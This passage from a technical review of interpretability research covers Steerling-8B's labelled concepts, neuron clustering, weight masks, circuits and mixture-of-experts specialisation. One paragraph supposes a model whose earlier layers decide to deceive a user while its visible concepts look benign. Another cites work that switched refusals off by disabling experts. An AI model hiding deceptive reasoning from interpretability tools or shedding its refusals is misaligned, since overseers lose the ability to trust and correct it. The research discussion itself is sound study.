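The unlabelled concepts also have very little space to share. To save memory, Guide Labs builds their 101,196 vectors from only 256 underlying directions, which leaves about 395 concepts per dimension, compared with about eight for the labelled concepts. With so many concepts per dimension, the vectors have to overlap, although the company says that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. Each concept does have its own activation, which an engineer can read directly. The overlap appears once the vectors are added together.

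Editing the output can also cause side effects. Guide Labs once subtracted the contribution of a concept for academic and commercial publishing. This suppressed words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin", but it also promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint", because the concept's vector had been lowering their logits. The company now subtracts only the contributions that raise a word's logit. This avoids promoting unrelated words, but it means suppressing a concept isn't the exact reverse of adding it.

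### Does training for readability make the explanation misleading?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, described the model as essentially an ordinary one with a sparse autoencoder before its output layer. It argued that training the autoencoder to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

Guide Labs has a good answer to part of this. The concepts' vectors feed directly into the logits, so if the residual stays fixed, an engineer can calculate how changing one activation will affect the output and then check the prediction. The company offers a guarantee only about particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a token, and does not claim to explain every neuron or attention head.

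The objection is stronger for the model's decision than for its final logits. A transformer's earlier layers could compute the decision to deceive a user, and the answer could then pass through accurate concepts for finance and a polite tone. None of the four losses rewards the model for exposing the reason for its answer. The labels mostly describe the subject of the training text, and only eight of the 33,732 concern alignment.

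Researchers can use Guide Labs' published code to investigate how much the model relies on the labelled concepts. The company provides a notebook that splits the logit of each predicted token into known, unknown and residual shares. A stricter test would switch off the unknown and residual parts together and measure how much of the model's ability remains.

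## Do networks form modules without being told to?

Training with labels can give each unit a chosen meaning, but ordinary training doesn't explicitly require different functions to stay separate. There are still reasons to expect some separation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to keep activity sparse, and mentions an image network that split into one part for faces and another for objects without being explicitly trained to do so.

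Researchers look for modules in three main ways. They divide the neurons into groups with few connections between them, search for the weights that each function needs, or remove parts and see what fails. These methods often give conflicting results for the same kind of network.

### Cutting the network into clusters

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose thickness is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. They scored a division into k groups by its normalised cut:

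n-cut = c₁/v₁ + c₂/v₂ + … + c_k/v_k

Here c₁ is the total weight of the connections that leave group 1, and v₁ is the total weight of all connections at the neurons in group 1. A connection inside the group counts twice in v₁, once for each end. Without the division by v, the best cut would often just detach one weakly connected neuron. Dividing by v gives a group of one neuron a score of 1, the worst possible, because all its connections leave the group.

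Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary. For example, if two groups have total connection weights of 20 and 10, and the connections between them have a total weight of 2, the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/10 = 0.3 and the average share is 15%.

Finding the best division is too slow for large graphs, so the researchers used spectral clustering, a standard approximation, to make 12 groups. Because any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance, they also shuffled the weights within each layer many times and clustered the shuffled networks.

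Their scores, divided by 12, give these average shares of weight crossing a boundary:

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| The same, trained with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| The same, trained with an L1 penalty | 83.9% | 22.7% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet photos | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photos | 34.4% | 34.9% |
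| Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet photos | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Most of these networks are more clustered than their shuffled versions, by a small but statistically reliable amount. In the digit classifiers, about 70% or more of the weight still crosses a boundary between groups. Inception-V3 has much cleaner groups, but so do its shuffled versions, which means the groups come from the branches its designers built in. The L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, made the trained network far less clustered than its shuffled versions. Small convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same weights across the whole picture) were no more clustered than expected by chance after pruning.

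The clusters seem to come from learning. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, the networks that couldn't learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. With a smaller set of random images, networks that memorised the labels became more clustered.

It is less clear that the clusters correspond to functions. Networks trained to add two digits shown side by side were more clustered, relative to shuffled versions, than networks trained to name a single digit from two examples of it. This fits the idea that separate clusters process the two halves of the image. But if each kind of image got its own cluster, training on a mixture of two unrelated sets of images should have produced cleaner clusters than training on either set alone, and it did not.

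### Finding the weights that each function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that grouping neurons can miss functional modules, because two functions might use the same neuron but reach it through different weights. They therefore looked for modules among the weights.

Their method trains an on-off switch for each weight, to keep only the weights that one function needs. OpenAI's later search for circuits works similarly, but its switches control nodes. The switches can only keep or remove a weight, because rescaling weights could create a new function instead of revealing one the network had already learned.

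One study tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function recurs. In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. With only the addition weights left on, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

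One test of reuse involved networks trained to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition twice, with few weights in common, whereas a programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. When only the weights for a + b were left on, the feedforward network got 100% of the a + b sums right and 1% of the c + d sums, which is what guessing would give. When those weights were removed instead, it got 20% of the a + b sums right and 94% of the c + d sums.

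The second result is the stronger evidence. Choosing what to remove can create an ability that the network didn't use before, as the nonsense task in the work on sparse models showed. But here the choice of which weights to remove depended only on a + b, so it is unlikely to have created the ability to compute c + d.

So the networks did have modules, but their boundaries followed the inputs and outputs more than the function. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the weights would also have to carry different inputs to the same place, in the same format, and send the results back. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026), which tracks how a language model divides tasks early in training, also concludes that the data and architecture largely determine the division before learning begins, and training then amplifies it.

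The lack of reuse can affect how a network handles new combinations. The researchers trained networks on a full set of commands such as "jump twice", then searched for the weights needed for a subset that already illustrated all the rules. With only those weights, the networks did badly on the remaining commands. For one subset, the search removed almost half of the output weights for "jump". The networks had apparently learned separate patterns for some combinations rather than a general rule.

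Image classifiers also had some weights that mattered mainly for one class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Modules might also lie along directions that combine many neurons. Saha and colleagues tested for this at three levels. At each level, they rewrite a layer's activations, h, as

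z = Qh

and divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. The levels differ in what Q may do:

- At the neuron level, Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- At the rotation level, Q can turn the whole space, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to those in the other blocks.
- At the linear level, Q can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit on how unequally it stretches different directions.

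Each level includes the ones before it. To see what skewing adds, suppose a layer stores a + b in neuron 1 and b in neuron 2. The direction for a is (1, 0) and the direction for b is (1, 1), which are not at right angles. Removing everything along the first direction leaves (0, b), which loses part of b's pattern. A linear map can separate the two contributions and remove only a, leaving (b, b).

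The main experiments used recurrent networks, which update a list of activations at each time step. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of animals and people. For a chosen pair of tasks, the researchers trained Q so that each block held enough information for one task. They then removed one block at every time step while the network ran, and measured its accuracy on both tasks. The score is

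score = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

with negative results counted as zero.

In a separate experiment, a network had to report either the motion or the colour of moving dots, and was right 87.2% of the time on each task. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion to 50.8%, about the level of guessing, and accuracy on colour to 83.6%. Removing the colour block reduced accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives a score of about 0.28. Since guessing gives 50% accuracy, even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37.

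For the 11-task networks, the researchers mainly compared two tasks that share no obvious computation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They tried two fixed functions for the neurons, softplus, which is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh, which squeezes a neuron's summed input to between −1 and 1.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
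|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks had modules made of neurons. The tanh networks had almost none, and an automated search for better sets of neurons raised their score only to 0.08. But the tanh networks did have separable directions. The difference may arise because a softplus neuron stays near zero for any strongly negative input sum, which makes it easy to leave out of a task, while a tanh neuron is near zero only when its input sum is near zero.

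### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces, meaning sets of directions, in ordinary image and language models. For images, they combined photographs with the styles of paintings and trained Q to separate what a picture shows from how it looks. For each test picture, they then found the closest pictures in each subspace.

In Swin Base, an image transformer, the nearest pictures in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the original's style as the nearest pictures in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with sets of neurons. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.02. Several other kinds of image model gave similar results, but the ResNet family showed little separation at any level.

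For language, one subspace was meant to group sentences with the same meaning and the other to group sentences with the same grammatical structure. To score each subspace, the researchers subtracted the other subspace's success at the same task from its own, then divided the difference by its own success. When they counted only the nearest sentence in GPT-2 XL, sets of neurons scored zero for both syntax and meaning. Rotation scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and the linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79. Paraphrases often share words, which makes grouping by meaning easier, but the sentences that shared a structure had few words in common.

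These results are weaker evidence for modules than those from the recurrent networks. They show that a researcher can separate two kinds of information, but nobody removed a subspace while the model was doing a task. That test matters because a network can represent something along a direction without needing that direction. In the experiment with moving dots, single directions predicted the motion and colour signals well, but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

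The retrieval test may also exaggerate the benefit of linear maps. Whether two pictures count as close depends on how much the map stretches each direction. A linear map can therefore improve its score by enlarging useful differences within a subspace, even if it separates the two functions no better than a rotation does.

### What is a fitted module worth?

A more flexible map offers more chances to find a separation. In a layer of 256 neurons, a rotation has 32,640 adjustable angles, while an unrestricted linear map has 65,536 adjustable numbers. For the 11-task networks, the linear map also started from the best rotation, and the researchers kept whichever version did best on an approximate score. Some of the improvement from one level to the next therefore comes from the extra flexibility and the training procedure.

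However, several controls by Saha and colleagues suggest that flexibility alone isn't enough. In the moving-dots experiment, the fitted linear maps averaged 0.26 in this set of tests. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. In Swin Base, shuffling the style and content labels removed nearly all the separation.

The method also failed, as it should, to separate tasks that need much the same computation, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing two shown one after the other. For such pairs, the best score with any tested linear map was 0.05. The method also couldn't separate the content of a picture of a digit from which digit it was, since the content determines the digit.

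So the separation depends on something in the network, but the fitted blocks aren't a list of the network's natural parts, because the researchers chose the two functions in advance. In the moving-dots experiment, removing everything outside the two modules reduced accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72%, so the modules left out something that both functions needed.

A fitted subspace can still be useful to an engineer who already knows which function to target. The engineer applies Q, sets one block to zero and converts the result back with the inverse of Q. This can disable one function while largely sparing another, as it did in the recurrent networks.

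But it draws no boundary between neurons. The edit usually changes every neuron's activation, so an engineer can't pick out a group of neurons to delete, inspect separately or move to another network. The functions can also affect each other inside a neuron. Suppose a tanh neuron receives a + b, where a is near 0. If b is 0, a small change in a changes the neuron's output by almost the same amount. If b is 2, the same change has about 7% of that effect. The network may therefore store two signals in a separable form but mix them when it computes with them. To change how the network computes one function, an engineer would have to edit weights that the other function uses too.

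### Do circuits in language models belong to one task?

A circuit in a language model could serve as a module if mostly the same parts were active on every example of a task (consistency) and the circuit had little effect on other tasks (specificity). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions.

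For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They estimated effects with integrated gradients and RelP, the two methods that Arora and colleagues had compared.

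| Measured with integrated gradients | Heads and whole MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The large parts were consistent but not specific to a task. Removing the circuit for addition hurt a different task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. This isn't surprising, because a whole MLP contains thousands of neurons that many tasks may need. In one Llama model, 17 parts, 14 of them MLPs, appeared in the circuits for all six tasks.

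The neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task or to closely related tasks, but most of them changed from one example to the next. RelP gave a similar contrast. Sparse-autoencoder features, tested in only one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

A task may have a small stable core of neurons and a much larger set that varies with the wording or subject. This could reconcile the 3.9% figure with the finding of Arora and colleagues that about 200 neurons can reproduce subject-verb agreement across many sentences. In these models, 10% of the neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, and many of them probably have tiny effects whose ranking changes easily. The share that recurs is still about a thousand neurons per example, and removing the recurring neurons did serious damage on most tasks.

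The choice of method also affects which circuit a researcher finds. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. With integrated gradients alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. This is a serious problem for an engineer who wants to remove an ability, because the choice of method may change the proposed module more than the choice of task does.

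Separation may be easier to find between broad areas than between individual tasks. *Pre-carved Niches* describes a 2026 study by Han and colleagues that covered 46 tasks in four areas. In six language models, removing the units for one area selectively affected that area. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) damaged parts of models to imitate language disorders caused by brain injury. It found circuits for distinct language functions, but the resulting disorders were heavily entangled.

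### Can a whole classifier be taken apart?

Most of these tests check whether one or two functions are separable. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask whether an entire classifier can be divided into smaller classifiers, one for each class, that together give the same answers as the original. They call this property decompositionality.

In their experiments, a division has to meet three conditions:

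- The combined parts must disagree with the original network on at most 10% of difficult inputs, the fifth for which its top two classes have the closest scores.
- No two parts may have an overlap above 0.5. The overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that either one uses.
- Each part must leave out at least 30% of the original units.

The first condition focuses on difficult inputs because overall accuracy can hide changes on those inputs. The other two rule out copying the whole network once per class. To find the parts, the researchers trained a set of switches for each class, much as Csordás and colleagues had done, but these switches mainly controlled whole neurons or channels instead of single weights.

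Only one of the four combinations of model and dataset passed. A small version of BERT that sorted text into 14 categories disagreed with its divided version on 5.2% of difficult inputs, and the largest overlap between parts was 0.36. The same kind of model failed when sorting news articles into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, also failed. According to the paper's abstract, language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries" when divided, but one of the two language tests failed.

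Even in the successful case, the largest overlap between parts was 0.36, close to what random selection would give. Each part kept half of the units, and two random halves of a network share on average a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so their expected overlap is about 1/3. The result shows that the classes don't all need the same half of the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses separate units for each class.

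In BERT, removing single weights instead of whole neurons gave the opposite failure. One method changed only 1% of the difficult answers, but its parts had an overlap of 0.99. Image classifiers showed a similar trade-off. That trade-off is compatible with the class-specific weights that Csordás and colleagues found in image classifiers, if each class has a few weights of its own and shares most of the network with the other classes.

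Lee and colleagues suggest that image models may have intrinsic barriers to decomposition. Their tests can't establish this because the tests switched off only existing units and weights. A tanh network in Saha and colleagues' experiments would also have looked inseparable if nobody had tried combinations of neurons.

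## Do mixture-of-experts models divide into modules with readable jobs?

In most of the networks tested so far, researchers had to search for boundaries between modules. A mixture-of-experts model has boundaries from the start, because its designers replace each MLP with many separate experts. They chose this design for efficiency rather than readability. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such a model may use only 2–15% of its parameters on each input. Many large language models use this design, including Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini. If experts had clear jobs, these models would already contain readable modules.

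### How a router chooses experts

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router, a table of weights that turns a token's vector x into one score per expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores. In a common version, softmax turns those k scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output is

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where E₁(x) is the output of the first chosen expert and g₁ is its weight. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two compute nothing.

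Without further measures, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Designers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard form for N experts:

penalty = αN(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here f₁ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to the first expert, P₁ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the penalty's strength. With four experts and one chosen per token, the penalty is α if the router uses them evenly and 4α if it gives one expert probability 1 for every token.

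Penalising uneven use of the experts within each small batch works against specialisation by topic. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small batch may cover only a few topics. If a batch contained only medical text, the penalty would be lowest when the router spread the medical tokens over all the experts, so training would discourage a dedicated medical expert. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that experts specialise more when training balances their use over a larger, global batch.

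Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical explanation. The router's scores are weighted sums, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. If the tokens in a batch share a component that favours one expert, that expert gets too many of them. The researchers proved, for a simplified model, that balancing pushes the router to ignore the shared component. In a batch about one topic, that component could identify the topic. The router in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with a balancing penalty, suppressed the shared component in deeper layers. The researchers saw no such pattern in two models that used another balancing method.

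### What experts learn in toy models

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features into a narrow layer and then restores them. They compared a dense network with 20 hidden dimensions to networks that split 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts had less superposition, meaning they stored fewer features per dimension. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other inside those experts. The dense network restored features more accurately however rare they were, but its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

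In the dense toy models, a slight change in a feature's rarity or importance could abruptly change whether the network ignored it, gave it its own dimension or overlapped it with other features. In models with two or three experts, most of these transitions became gradual.

An expert's job may depend as much on its starting weights as on any natural division in the data. In networks with 20 features and four experts, Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's initial weights so that each expert began with a random group of five features. After training, each expert gave a direction free of overlap only to the most important feature or features in its starting group. In a larger toy model with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature free of overlap. Assigning features to experts at the start reduced that number to 335.

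Experts may also divide the work by combinations of features, rather than taking one feature each. In a toy model with two features and three experts, the most accurate network used one expert when only the first feature was present, another when only the second was present, and the third when both were, so two experts handled the first feature. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie found in 2022 that modular systems trained end to end often fail to specialise well, so a modular design doesn't guarantee a good division of work.

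### Are neurons clearer inside experts?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for reduced mixing in real language models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as nouns, capital letters, loops in code and fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they used classifiers limited to a few neurons. They measured success by F1, which is 1 if a classifier finds every example of the concept with no false alarms.

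The classifiers often needed only one neuron to do nearly as well as possible in the mixture-of-experts models, but usually needed more in the dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, a related dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts at a time, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons become less polysemantic as routing becomes sparser.

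The comparison favours experts in two ways, though. The researchers reported the best result for each concept, chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens were nouns, a classifier that always answered "noun" would have an F1 of 0.95. inneratom-ai's clustering test exposed the same problem. Neurons in experts may well be clearer, but the router's selection of tokens and the larger number of candidates probably account for some of the difference.

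### Can one description cover a whole expert?

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe entire experts. A language model read the 20 passages in which an expert added the most to the residual stream, along with the words the expert promoted there, and wrote a one-sentence label. A language model then used the label to distinguish ten more of the expert's strongest passages from ten that belonged to other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and a Qwen3 expert responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks like these instead of covering broad subjects such as biology.

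They support this by sorting the model's vocabulary into clusters and measuring how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers of OLMoE, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But splitting categories into smaller ones can't reduce this kind of measure and usually increases it, so the result is weaker evidence that experts do narrow tasks than it looks.

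Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method more strictly. They drew examples from everything the router sent to an expert, not only its strongest passages, and used 15 positive examples for every 85 negative ones. The labels had an average F1 of 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on this test and 0.67 on the original one, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the labels in OLMoE did only slightly better than the 0.26 baseline. Like neurons, experts seem to have strong activity that fits a simple description and much other activity that doesn't.

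To find out what the descriptions missed, Lasy and colleagues identified the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single domain, its features should all fall into one cluster. Instead, each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in the tested layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the tested layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. The exact count depends on how finely the algorithm divides meanings, since anatomy and diseases might fall into separate clusters. But some experts covered topics that are hard to describe as one job. For example, one was active for both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

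Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts, like neurons, combine unrelated subjects because subjects that rarely occur together don't interfere much. When they wrote descriptions that covered many of an expert's features, the F1 score rose to 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 in OLMoE. An expert can therefore be partly describable even if it has more than one job.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

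Specialisation by subject may exist at a finer level than the expert, in individual neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, estimated how much each expert neuron contributed on nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. For each kind, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, while different kinds shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%.

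They then looked at neurons selected for only one kind of text. Depending on the model, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of these neurons for a given kind, and the router sent those experts more tokens of that kind. But the same experts also had neurons for other subjects. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed, because an expert can receive more medical text than most others without specialising in medicine.

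Some experts may be generalists. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on exam questions from nine subject areas. In representative layers, a group of two to five experts received 30–70% of the total routing weight across subjects. But they mostly recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, which could make routing look more uniform than it is.

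### Does removing an expert remove one function?

An accurate label does not show that an expert is separable. Herbst and colleagues tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to fit their labels. For example, one expert should be active at "the" and promote "room" in "We need to address the elephant in the room". The tested expert was usually among the eight experts in its layer that most strongly promoted the target word directly. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80% of the time.

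The second figure is not impressive, because OLMoE selects eight of its 64 experts for each token, so an average expert goes unselected 87.5% of the time. Being among the top eight contributors also requires little more than being selected. The test shows that labels help predict when the router will select an expert, but it measures contributions without removing anything.

Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed their group of generalist experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% when they suppressed the group in an early layer, to 9% in a middle layer and to 3% in a late one. They didn't compare this with suppressing other experts, so the damage might not be specific to the group. After the late-layer suppression, the model still answered 62% of the questions but got only 3% of all questions right. Random guessing would have done better, so the suppression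 probably disrupted more than knowledge or reasoning.

Other studies have removed experts to target a particular behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite one that removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, and another that switched refusals of unsafe requests on or off by disabling a few experts. These results could be useful to engineers, but they concern groups of experts and don't show that those experts have no other jobs. None of these experiments is a double dissociation between two single experts.

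It isn't clear that experts are the best units to remove. Zhou and colleagues compared removing whole experts with removing the least important neurons across all experts. When they kept 75% of GLM-4.7-Flash, the better version of neuron removal averaged 71.9% on 11 tests, compared with 69.0% for expert removal and 74.7% for the intact model. When they kept half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert removal did better, averaging 60.8% compared with 52.7% for neuron removal.

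The information an expert produces also doesn't stay inside it. Suppose an expert active on "plaintiff" adds information about law to the residual stream. Attention can carry that information to a later word, where the router chooses different experts. Removing the first expert would then change what happens at a token it never processed. Experts compute separately, but unlike the modules Parnas wanted, they all write to the same residual stream.

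### Designs that separate experts further

Some researchers have changed the design to make experts more readable. MONET uses very many experts, so that each can cover less. MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU neurons, few of which are active at once, and a router that takes this sparsity into account. Lasy and colleagues accept that having very many experts can make routing more readable, but object that this takes more experts than is efficient or than leading open models typically have.

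Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, instead limited what each expert can change. Each layer of their language model has 768 experts with eight neurons each. An expert reads the whole residual stream but can change only one of its 768 numbers, and no other expert in that layer can change that number. The router selects 38 experts per token.

They first tried the idea on artificial data with 32 known hidden causes. An ordinary mixture of experts and one whose experts had separate outputs were about equally good at choosing experts according to the cause. But removing one expert's outputs from the network with separate outputs harmed predictions for fewer causes than removing an equally large block of outputs from the ordinary one.

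For the language models, a judge model described what each number in a layer's output responded to, based on 20 passages where its value was high. It then scored how well the description fitted 20 further passages. Vague descriptions can fit almost anything, so the researchers also scored a description borrowed from another number. With r as the first score and q as the second,

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

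| Layer type | Own description (r) | Borrowed description (q) | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Experts with separate outputs | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

Descriptions of ordinary experts fitted best, but they fitted other numbers almost as well. Descriptions of separate outputs were much more specific to what they described, but a random rotation removed most of this advantage. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's outputs scored 0.489, slightly below the separate outputs.

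The low score for ordinary experts doesn't contradict the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who studied neurons inside experts. Mankash and colleagues studied what the experts add to the residual stream, which has no preferred basis in an ordinary model. Their test used only passages with high values, so each number could have other meanings at lower values. Ordinary experts predicted text better, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.42 for separate outputs, though they used 3% more computation and a third more parameters.

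The separation holds only within one layer's update. Attention and later layers can mix the numbers again, and several paths can support the same prediction. For the prompt "A right angle is 90", Mankash and colleagues traced a path through four numbers in different layers, all with labels related to quantities and measurement. Setting all four to zero reduced the probability of "degrees" only from 0.715 to 0.670.

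## Can training draw module boundaries where the designer wants them?

The designer of a mixture-of-experts model sets the boundaries of each expert but has little control over which subjects or skills it learns. Other researchers have tried to influence where in a network training puts each subject or skill. Some penalise long connections and let modules form wherever that keeps connections short. Others fix groups of neurons in advance and either reward separation between them or make them compete. A more direct approach is to control which weights each example can update.

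### Charging for connections

A long nerve fibre uses energy, takes up space and delays signals, so neuroscientists have long suspected that brains are modular partly because modules save wiring. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this idea by evolving small simulated networks. Each network received eight pixels and had to report whether both the left and right halves contained a certain kind of pattern. In each of 25,000 generations, the networks that did best left the most copies, with random mutations. In some runs, selection also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths.

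Networks with this wiring cost scored 0.42 on a standard measure of structural modularity, compared with 0.18 for networks without it. When each network was divided in the most modular way, the left and right pixels fell in different modules in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. In 39% of runs with the cost, the network had a pair of neurons that gave perfect answers for the two halves. When the task changed from detecting patterns in both halves to detecting one in either half, networks with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for those without it.

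Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each level of modularity and wiring cost. Perfect networks existed at both high and low modularity, so rewarding correct answers alone didn't favour modules. The same is probably true of ordinary training. The wiring cost also increased modularity somewhat even on a task that required considering all eight pixels together, so a visible cluster of connections doesn't prove that the task has a matching separate part. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that wiring costs also lead modules to form hierarchies.

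Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the idea to gradient descent. They give every neuron a position on a plane and add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of d × |w| over all connections)

d = A × sideways distance + gap between layers

Here w is a connection's weight and A sets how much sideways distance matters. A similar term penalises biases. Suppose A is 2 and the gap is 0.1. A weight of 0.5 between neurons 0.8 apart sideways adds 0.5 × (2 × 0.8 + 0.1) λ = 0.85λ to the penalty. If the neurons are directly opposite each other, the same weight adds 0.05λ.

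Gradient descent can shrink a long connection, but it can't move a neuron. Every 200 steps or so, the method therefore takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and tries swapping each with others in the same layer. It keeps the swap that saves the most wiring. Swapped neurons keep their connections, so the network still computes the same thing.

One network learned two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two parallel parts with no connections visible between them in a drawing of the network. Another learned the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One of its layers had a single active neuron, whose activation closely tracked the sum under the square root. In that case, the penalty produced a neuron with a clear meaning as well as sparse wiring.

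Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest at most. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error rose by about 28% on one set of formulas, eightfold on another and elevenfold on a third, but it remained small in absolute terms.

A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (where the total wraps around to zero at 59) split into three modules. Removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but a majority vote should usually survive the loss of one voter, and this network's accuracy did not. The modules are separate in the wiring, but they all contribute to the same function.

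Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found more distinct functions in small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, that control an agent on a grid. The researchers changed the penalty to grow with the logarithm of a weight's size, so that one large weight is penalised less than two weights half as large. Separate modules formed for horizontal and vertical movement, and the researchers confirmed their roles by changing the weights before running the agent. When the agent had to reach one of two keys, both modules still used the input that identified the right key, because both needed it.

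Stronger penalties gave cleaner boundaries but moderately reduced the agents' success. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the networks also came to rely more on the goal's position than on the obstacles' positions. Some of the separation may therefore have come from the networks ignoring useful information.

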